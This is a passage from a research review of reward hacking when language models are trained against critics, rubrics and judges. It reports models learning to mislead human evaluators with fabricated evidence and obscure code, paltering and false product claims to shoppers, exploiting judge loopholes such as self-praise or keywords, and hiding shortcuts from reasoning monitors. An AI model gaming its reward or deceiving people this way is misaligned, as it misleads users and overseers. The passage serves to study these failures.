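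Better criteria and a better way of combining points cannot fully replace each other. If no criterion forbids padding, an answer loses no points for it, however the points are combined. And when the parts of an answer are valuable only together, adding up their points gives the wrong score even if the criteria are better. For example, advice about fluids is of little use to a parent whose newborn should already be on the way to hospital, but a weighted sum still gives points for it.

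Other studies also find that the way scores for individual criteria are combined matters. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, mapped which criteria depend on others and reduced the credit for a criterion when the one it depends on fails. The dependent criterion keeps 60 percent of its credit if the dependence is weak, 20 percent if it is strong, and none if it applies only when the other criterion is met. Compared with an ordinary sum, this raised the average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 66.6 to 73.9 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

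Lv and colleagues also wrote the same dependencies into the criteria and kept the ordinary sum. This achieved a little over half of the improvement, so clearer criteria and a better way of combining scores both helped here too. An all-or-nothing version of their method did worse than the ordinary sum, perhaps because a single mistake by the verifier then removes credit an answer deserves. They state that their method cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

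*LongTraceRL* (2026) normally gives rubric points only to correct answers. When the researchers also gave them to wrong answers, which let points make up for a failure, the model's average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, even though its total reward was higher. The model had shifted towards listing names that resembled the ones the rubric rewarded. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues give no reward to answers that fail an essential criterion, but they did not test that rule separately from the rest of their method.

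Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all this in *From Structure to Validity*. They kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed how the points were combined, and checked how often the resulting score picked the better of two existing answers. With one judge, the ordinary sum was right 73.2 percent of the time, and the alternatives were right 72.2 to 72.6 percent of the time. With a second judge, the best alternative beat the sum by only 0.3 percentage points.

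The two results are compatible. Nobody had optimised those existing answers against the sum, and in ordinary writing an answer that gets the main decision right usually gets the details right too. Training weakens that link by rewarding correct details even without the right decision. Developers therefore can't pick a safe scoring rule just by testing it on existing answers.

Some researchers change the checklist but not how the score is calculated from it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes criteria during training, and *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes faults in the checklist before training.

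### Why medicine suffered most

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* covers three other subjects, with a separate model for each. The researchers compared them by scoring answers on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and distinguishes supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how training changed this score and how much two of the edits added to the ordinary sum before training.

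| Subject | Score change, sum of points | Score change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The medical rubrics gave a large reward for a bare mention, and results worsened most in medicine. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a model can't supply by just naming something, and 195 of the 300 naming edits in science left the reward unchanged. But the rubrics in all four subjects rewarded correct material that the question hadn't requested, so a science model could still gain reward by writing more. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them reversed little of the decline, so the wording mattered more there.

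The researchers cannot fully explain why writing improved. Its rubrics also rewarded extra material, but adding material may simply make a story better. Rubric length also varies by subject, averaging 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the others, so four subjects are not enough to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the checklist.

It isn't clear that training made the science answers worse. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in about 90 percent of the comparisons where it gave a firm verdict, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the trained model's more complete answers even though far more of them failed its check for needless material than before training.

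No physician or scientist compared the answers in either study. On HealthBench's criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians nearly as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). This makes the medical result more credible than the science result. But the model agrees with physicians least on criteria about how complex a response should be, which is a serious weakness when the answers it judges are too long.

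The policies were also small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A stronger model could judge more reliably how urgent a case is, so it would have less reason to skip that decision. But under an ordinary sum of points, it would still be rewarded for adding everything else.

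## Does the pressure also produce misleading framing and poor overall strategy?

Models rewarded by fact-checkers and checklists mostly left things out or added too much. The medical answers that made their main advice hard to find came closer to misleading framing. The clearest measurements of framing, however, come from models trained to please human judges who had no critic to help them, and those models did become more misleading. The evidence on overall strategy is much weaker, and most of it comes from software, where automatic tests serve as the critic.

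### Better arguments for wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and tested whether people could still judge their work. In the reading task, the model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could check people's judgments against them.

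One version of the reading reward came from a model that predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other came from a model that predicted which of two chatbot answers users would prefer. The programming policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

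Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
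| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved (the false-positive rate) rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after training, while the model's correctness barely changed. Evaluators put in no less effort than before. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

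The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Those models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The faulty reward, not reinforcement learning itself, was therefore the cause of the misleading answers.

Persuasion probably explains only part of the increase in errors, though. In the first reading run, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, about 5 points of the increase must have come from people rejecting right answers more often. With 250 questions, some of this could be chance, but it suggests that the arguments also became harder to judge in general.

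### What changed in the outputs

Before training, the reading model often argued badly for wrong answers. In one case it began by defending choice A and ended by defending choice B, an inconsistency evaluators easily spotted. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. It also picked out fragments of the passage that supported the wrong answer.

Selective quotation of this kind is a fault of framing, since every quoted fragment can be genuine. But the trained model also invented evidence, including statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research papers. The original model had also invented evidence, but less convincingly. An invented quotation is a false statement that a critic with the passage could flag. The rise in false positives therefore reflects both misleading framing and fabrication, and Wen and colleagues do not report how much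 each contributed.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's own three to five tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program got past the evaluator even though it passed only 27 percent of the problem's full test set. The original model's program passed 58 percent but did not get past the evaluator.

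The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read. They had more tangled branches and loops, and fewer helper functions, the small named units that let a reader check a program piece by piece. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied instead on running tests, which the model had learned to pass.

This is the closest either study of human judgment comes to training against a local critic, because two easy tests are a very narrow critic. Nobody read the programs during training, so the policy cannot have been rewarded for obscurity. Readability more likely declined because nothing in the reward favored it. That looks like displacement, but the measurements cover only incorrect programs from one small model.

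### Misleading people with true statements

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk produced without regard to whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for four forms of it in language models:

- *Paltering* is misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent, attractive language with no useful content.
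- *Weasel words* are vague phrases that avoid a firm commitment, such as "studies suggest our product may help".
- *Unverified claims* are confident assertions without evidence.

The invented battery memo is a case of paltering if its writer knew about the permit.

The main benchmark, Marketplace, has 1,200 shopping scenarios. The AI assistant has full or partial information about each product's features, while the shopper sees only the price and has to ask about the rest. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF that trained them to satisfy users. They also used BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, and Political Neutrality, a set of prompts about political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. Another language model, o3-mini, labelled the answers.

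| Form | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |

All four forms became more common on all three benchmarks, but the increases were far larger on Marketplace. Users also gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent of the trained model's answers, a rise of 48 percent.

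Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers measured how well shoppers' purchases served them, then estimated how much each form of bullshit changed this result with the other three held constant. Before training, paltering lowered the result by 0.49 and unverified claims by 0.58, a difference too small to be meaningful. After training, paltering lowered it by 0.89, while unverified claims lowered it by 0.53, about as much as before. Weasel words did slight harm before training and none afterwards.

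These labels may be unreliable, because people hardly agree about what counts as bullshit. Human labellers' agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's labels matched the human majority 70 to 90 percent of the time, which is decent, but the majority view is a weak standard when people disagree this much.

### The experiment with a critic is missing

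The Marketplace models also made false claims to shoppers. When the cheapest product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, the rate at which one model claimed the product had it rose from 12 percent before training to 68 percent afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 21 to 84 percent.

The model apparently did not become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues measured this with a Bullshit Index:

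BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model internally assigns to a statement and whether it tells the user the statement is true. An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its internal estimates, and an index near 1 means they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. Part of this rise may be mechanical, because the answers of a model that says yes to nearly everything vary little, which tends to weaken the correlation.

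A fact-checker with the product table could have flagged most of the false claims. If developers had included its verdicts in the reward, the policy's outputs might have become honest about the missing feature. Or the false claims might have given way to long descriptions of the product's real strengths, which would have moved the flaw from lying to paltering (misleading with true statements). Liang and colleagues did not run this experiment.

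The judges in both studies had no critic to help them, so the studies show that training can produce misleading framing, but not that critics shift flaws into framing. A critic could even reduce such framing by pointing out selective quotations to a reader with only three minutes, though CriticGPT's developers did not train a policy to test this.

### A critic that discourages doubt

In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes training its large model Kimi K2 partly on the model's own criticism. The company warned about this critic's effect on tone. For open-ended requests, K2 writes several answers, then acts as the critic and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. The critic also keeps learning from tasks with checkable answers, which should stop its judgments from drifting too far from reality.

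The core rubrics favour concise answers, natural conversation and a neutral tone. Two stricter rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid an answer from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why it is a good answer. Both rules target phrases that a critic can easily find.

In a section on limitations, Moonshot warns that this system may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. It gives two reasons:

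1. The rules penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong".
2. The rubrics reward one direct, decisive answer when the user asks for a recommendation or explanation, which may discourage answers that weigh several views.

Moonshot concludes that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. The two strict rules, as printed, do not mention hedging, so the critic may have applied them more broadly than their wording suggests.

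Penalizing hedges is the most direct route from local criticism to misleading framing in these sources. A critic can quote a hedge, and the model being trained can delete it. Suppose the battery memo says, "This supplier looks like the best choice, though we could not confirm that its factory can keep operating." A critic that penalizes hedging favors the version that stops after "choice". The shorter sentence may still be true, but a manager reading it would not learn that anything is uncertain.

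K2's other critics might not catch this. During training, a separate judge looked for factual claims unsupported by the material the model had been given. This helps catch invented facts, but the shortened recommendation contains none.

Moonshot describes overconfidence as a possible side effect of the rules used to train K2, but reports no measurements of it. K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. That ranking does not rule out overconfidence, because people who prefer confident answers would also vote for an overconfident model. A proper test would compare K2 with a copy trained without the rules, on questions where the right amount of doubt is known.

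Other developers also treat confident wording as a way to fool a judge. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judge not to give credit for length, headings, confident wording or stylistic polish in themselves, and to use only the criteria supplied. The first instruction should weaken the incentive to sound certain, but the second prevents the judge from penalizing a slanted answer unless a criterion covers the slant.

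### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are local critics because each one checks a particular behavior, and a failure shows that something specific is wrong. They don't measure whether a program is well designed or easy to maintain. People can judge those qualities, so researchers can look for flaws in the overall approach of programs that score well on tests.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks had taken the original human developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent did not see the developers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38 percent of the time.

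METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests.

| Problem found by the reviewers | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
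| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that the four passing submissions each needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work. That is about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task, though METR describes these estimates as very rough.

Adding up the percentages in the table gives the average number of problem types per submission. Submissions that failed the tests averaged 4.2 types of problem, of which 3.2 were unrelated to the core function. Submissions that passed averaged 3.3, of which 3.0 were unrelated to it. The share of problems outside the core function is therefore higher in passing submissions (92 percent, compared with 76 percent) because they have fewer problems in the core function, even though they also have slightly fewer outside it.

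### What maintainers rejected

The first study was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, reviewed 296 AI-written submissions, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The submissions covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code.

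The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model scores 50 percent if maintainers approve 34 percent of its attempts.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection:

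- **Core functionality:** the code did not properly solve the problem, or it had bugs.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** the change solved the problem but damaged another part of the project.
- **Code quality:** the code was too long, for instance, or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two reasons involve functional errors that the tests missed. Only the third concerns how the code was written, and it covers everything from clumsy style to a badly chosen design, so the figures are weak evidence about overall strategy. Many of these quality problems are also easy to point to. A reviewer can quote a badly formatted line, so a critic that read the code could probably flag it even though the tests don't.

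The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore whether a submission included adequate tests, which helped the models. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

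### Did the flaws move, or were they already there?

In the 2026 study, the share of attempts that maintainers would accept hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts moved from failing the tests to passing them and being rejected only for code quality. At first sight, this change looks like displacement.

METR's sorting method could produce this pattern by itself. METR classified each attempt by its most serious problem, so an attempt that failed the tests counted as a test failure regardless of its code quality. For example, if the older model's attempt has a bug and poor style, and the newer model's attempt has only the poor style, the first counts as a test failure and the second as a quality failure. Quality failures increase even though the style did not get worse.

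In the next step, from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was by contrast in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Neither fact fits a simple story in which each advance on tests lowers code quality, but neither rules out displacement, because these models differ in size, data and training methods as well as in how much their developers rewarded them for passing tests.

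The trend over time is no clearer. The models' scores improved 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but that difference is only weakly significant. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

Such observational results cannot show whether training moved the flaws or they were always there, because nobody knows how these models would have written code without rewards for passing tests. An experiment could train two copies of a model for equally long, reward only one for passing tests, and have maintainers record every flaw in both copies' work, including work that fails the tests. Wen and colleagues' programming run is closer to this design because it compares one model before and after training.

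Maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that had previously been accepted, so code can pass its tests and still fail review even when a person wrote it.

### A design flaw that no test could see

More recent models still write code of this kind. Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, had open-source maintainers write down what they require before merging a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks based on these requirements. In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output.

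The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's behavior would pass. But if somebody later changes where the new function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the change, which is a small example of a bad approach whose individual steps all work.

When Cognition introduced the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. A submission gets zero if it fails any essential requirement. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the criteria include both correct behavior and project conventions, so a low score can mean broken code, bad design or both. Cognition has since released version 2.0, and these scores don't measure how well the best current models perform.

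Overly strict tests can also distort an agent's approach. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects sometimes reject valid solutions, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. A policy trained on such tests would lose reward for a sound approach that differs from the original, which would encourage it to guess what the original developer did, even where another design was better.

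Training on tests has not necessarily made coding agents less useful overall. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down, but according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models appear to speed them up considerably. Training could still have moved some flaws to places the tests don't check.

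## How strong is the effect, and what makes it stronger?

Maintainers reject a lot of code that passes its tests, but nobody knows how much of the problem comes from training on tests. To measure an effect like this, researchers need to score each stage of a training run with both the proxy reward and a *held-out judge*, an evaluator that played no part in the reward. As optimisation increases, the two scores typically rise together at first and then separate. While the held-out score is still rising, the outputs are improving, but by less than the proxy reward suggests. Once the held-out score falls, further training is making the outputs worse.

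These curves measure the harm from over-optimisation in general. Displacement is only one possible cause of that harm, and you can't tell from a falling score which flaws caused it.

### The shape of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted formulas to such curves. Because human judgments would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

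They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training: the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in gold score, R, followed a different formula for each:

- best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

Here *d* is the distance from the original model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient α is the benefit from optimising, and β is how strongly over-optimisation reduces that benefit. The researchers fitted both coefficients separately for each method. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops working on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

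For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so *n* determines *d*. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, 10 answers give a divergence of 1.40, a *d* of 1.18 and a gain of 1.18 × (1 − 0.30), or about 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.0 when *d* is α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, the most the researchers tried, it drops to 0.66. The proxy score keeps rising, because adding answers can raise the highest score in the pool but never lower it.

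Under the best-of-n formula, the gain falls back to zero at twice the distance where it peaks. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Reinforcement learning also requires a far larger distance *d* for the same improvement, so a value of *d* from one method is a poor guide to the other.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the proxy. In their analysis, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

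√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human or model comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is already larger than log M, letting the policy move further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but slowly: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, increases √log M by only 40 percent. The formula fitted their results very well, although plain log M fitted almost as well. They tested it by selecting and reweighting existing answers and did not train policies.

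Current training methods don't always produce the initial rise. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. A judge model saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and its verdict was the only reward. The judges came to accept more of the policies' answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this. But average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any combination, and in several it fell steeply.

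When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judge was the problem for that policy. The smaller policy did not clearly improve with either reward.

### The amount of training

Both formulas imply that enough optimisation does harm, but the amount needed varies widely. In the medical checklist experiment where answers became less appropriate, over half of the decline came in the first 50 of 300 steps. In Wang's runs with the smaller policy, a weak judge lost 30 percent of its ability to reject wrong answers after about 14 steps, while the strongest judge took about 49 steps to lose as much.

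Other runs were still improving when they ended. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge model picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like it. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge rated the results. The six best combinations of judge and policy all peaked between steps 420 and 460, at or close to the end of the run.

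A developer therefore can't rely on the same number of training steps being safe every time. The safe number depends on the critic and the task, and only a held-out judge can show when a run has exceeded it.

### The size of the policy

We might expect a more capable policy to exploit a critic's weaknesses sooner. The evidence is mixed:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, having started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold was almost identical.
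- Raychev and colleagues found that it depended on the judge. With a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and the one with 4 billion around step 320, while smaller ones peaked near the end. With a judge that answered immediately, larger policies simply did better.
- In Wang's experiment, a judge with 3 billion parameters ended up accepting 86 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 78 percent of the larger policy's. With a judge of 7 billion parameters the order reversed, at 47 and 54 percent.
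- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking appeared only above a certain model size in one environment.

Model size also made little difference in Scale AI's checklist runs, which went up to 32 billion parameters. Within this range, size is a poor guide to how badly a policy will over-optimise. But leading models are much larger, and a threshold like the one in the last study could lie above 32 billion parameters.

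### The accuracy of the critic

Better critics usually reduce the damage. The following results are for Wang's smaller policy and three judges from one model family. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Judge's parameters | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
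| 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Even the best of these judges became about three times as likely to accept a wrong answer. It accepted one solution from the larger policy in which every step was correct except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

A judge's starting AUC is only a rough guide to how many wrong answers it will accept by the end of training. An OLMo judge with an AUC of 0.83 accepted 89 percent of wrong answers, while a Llama judge with an AUC of 0.84 accepted 76 percent. Scale AI's two checklist verifiers also differed far more in training than in their agreement with human experts.

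A critic that is more accurate on a fixed set of examples can be worse for training. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered immediately at every size Raychev and colleagues tested, but the policies trained by the immediate judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge was also a better trainer at 79.2 percent accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3 percent.

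The choice of rater may partly explain this reversal. The large judge that rated the stories also answered without reasoning, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the judges that came out ahead. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one produced with immediate-answer judges in only 42. In one setting where those judges came out ahead, 94 percent of the stories produced with them opened with the same line, which few readers would call good writing.

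### Random and systematic errors

A critic's error rate combines mistakes that have very different consequences. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error *random* if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Systematic errors are the only kind a policy can learn to trigger.

Suppose a critic randomly accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the advantage of being right is

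J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If both error rates are 20 percent, J is 0.6, and the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. Training favours wrong answers only if the two rates add up to more than 100 percent.

A critic that catches false claims but misses omissions makes a systematic error, even if its overall error rate is low. The following experiments are therefore relevant to whether flaws move.

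In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted errors in a program that checks arithmetic. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the policy stopped using that format.

Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it soon accepted nearly every wrong answer, and the policy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write something resembling code with a made-up result, and its real accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting answers with the word "Certainly" did less damage, since the policy could begin with that word and still do the sum. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few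 wrong answers at the start.

Training can reinforce the use of a loophole only after the policy has found it by chance. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One policy began exploiting this at step 150, after about 300 unboxed answers had earned a reward. Another policy produced only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the loophole.

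Wang and colleagues' experiments in CHERRL, a test environment where they planted biases in a checklist judge, give some idea of which loopholes a policy exploits first. The reward was the ordinary checklist score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The researchers tried four features (certain words, blessings, self-praise and a special format) on two sets of tasks. A policy with 4 billion parameters exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. On health questions, it began exploiting blessings at step 68, the favoured words at step 91 and self-praise only at step 460.

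The order matched how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. Training on ordinary quality makes features that often accompany good answers more common, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. If this holds for real critics, policies probably learn to omit things easily, because an answer that makes fewer claims tends to contain fewer false ones.

Self-praise was harmful even though it started late. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus. The models that learned to use blessings or favoured words scored 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the score before training, but they missed most of the improvement seen without the bonus.

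### Errors that steer a search

The same distinction matters outside reinforcement learning. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied a loop in which a language model searches for a good configuration of a prediction program. The model tries 8 of 96 configurations, criticising the results as it goes, and the system keeps the best one so far.

The researchers started with a sound search rule and replaced varying shares of its choices with random or deliberately bad ones. Random choices lowered AUC by less than 0.005, even when every choice was random. Deliberately bad choices caused real losses only when they made up more than 60 to 90 percent of the rounds, depending on the dataset.

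Both results make critics look safer than they would be in training. Sound guidance beat random search by only about 0.005, so random errors had little advantage to remove. The loop also always keeps its best configuration, whereas a training update can overwrite good behavior.

With real critics, the search sometimes did much worse than random search. With an 8-billion-parameter critic, it did worse on seven of eight datasets, and in the worst case reached an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.93. With stronger critics, it mostly came close to random search or slightly beat it, although with one 70-billion-parameter critic it still did worse on five of six datasets.

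A critic can also inherit systematic errors from its reference answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system that repeatedly rewrites an AI contract reviewer's instructions to raise the reviewer's score. A data bug had labelled an agreement as compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The reviewer correctly reported the omission, but the judge model relied on the faulty label and marked the report as a false alarm. The system then deleted the tax rules from the reviewer's instructions.

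In another of Wahi's cases, the system learned to fill each explanation with the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the reviewer became no better at finding defects. These reports come from one developer and lack controlled comparisons, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

Pressure on a model's written reasoning can also teach it to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still using them, as in the training run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* report.

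### The results side by side

The table covers the main training experiments so far. The last column gives the judge or standard behind the "got worse" column.

| Experiment | What training rewarded | What improved | What got worse | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, biographies | Accurate facts | Wrong facts 5.2 → 2.0, correct facts 12.2 → 17.1 | Less conversational in 66% of comparisons | GPT-4 |
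| *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, precision only | Share of supported claims | Precision 45.0% → 69.7% | Preferred to the original model only 43.5% of the time | GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025, LongFact | Answers with no unsupported claim | Unsupported claims 2.3 → 0.4 | True claims 20.3 → 10.8 | Automatic fact-checker |
| *From Refuse to Richness*, Qwen3-4B | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Fully supported answers 21% → 41% | Coverage 0.46 → 0.33 | Models with a checklist |
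| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stronger verifier | Medical checklist | Completeness 4.6 → 5.6 out of 7 | Overall quality 4.9 → 3.9 out of 7 | Three models without the checklist |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, smaller model | Medical checklist | Coverage 26.6 → 32.1 | Appropriateness 54.1 → 26.0 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians' criteria |
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Predicted human verdicts | Approval up 6.0 points | Wrong answers approved 41.0% → 65.1% | People, checked against known answers |
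| Liang and colleagues, shopping | User satisfaction | Top ratings up 48% | Paltering up 57.8% | o3-mini |
| Wang, weakest judge in the table above | Judge's verdict | Answers accepted 68% → 100% | Accuracy 33% → 9% | Answer key |
| Wang and colleagues, CHERRL, health | Checklist plus a bonus for self-praise | Proxy reward | HealthBench 42.8 → 36.1 | HealthBench criteria |

Averaging these losses into one figure makes no sense because they are in different units, and nobody has worked out how many missing facts are as bad as one point of overall quality. The size of a loss also depends on the judge, as the appropriateness scores showed.

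The starting points differ too. The model tested on LongFact, for example, had few errors to remove. Some researchers chose weak judges or planted biases to produce reward hacking, so an average would partly reflect how hard they tried to make training fail.

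## Which ways of training with critics keep flaws from moving?

In these experiments, rewarding answers that a judge preferred seems to have reduced irrelevant facts, and grouping medical criteria recovered part of the lost appropriateness. Other researchers have changed the critic, the rubric, or the way training uses them. Such changes can widen what the critic checks, or they can make its existing checks harder to game while leaving the same flaws unchecked. It is hard to tell which has happened if the judge used to measure success misses the same flaws as the training critic.

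In a few cases, training with a critic has produced outputs that are good as a whole. The clearest of these comes from mathematics.

### Rewarding a model for admitting gaps in its proofs

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by bad reasoning, so rewarding right answers doesn't reliably teach it to write valid proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a critic for the proofs themselves at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds and gives one of three scores:

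- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
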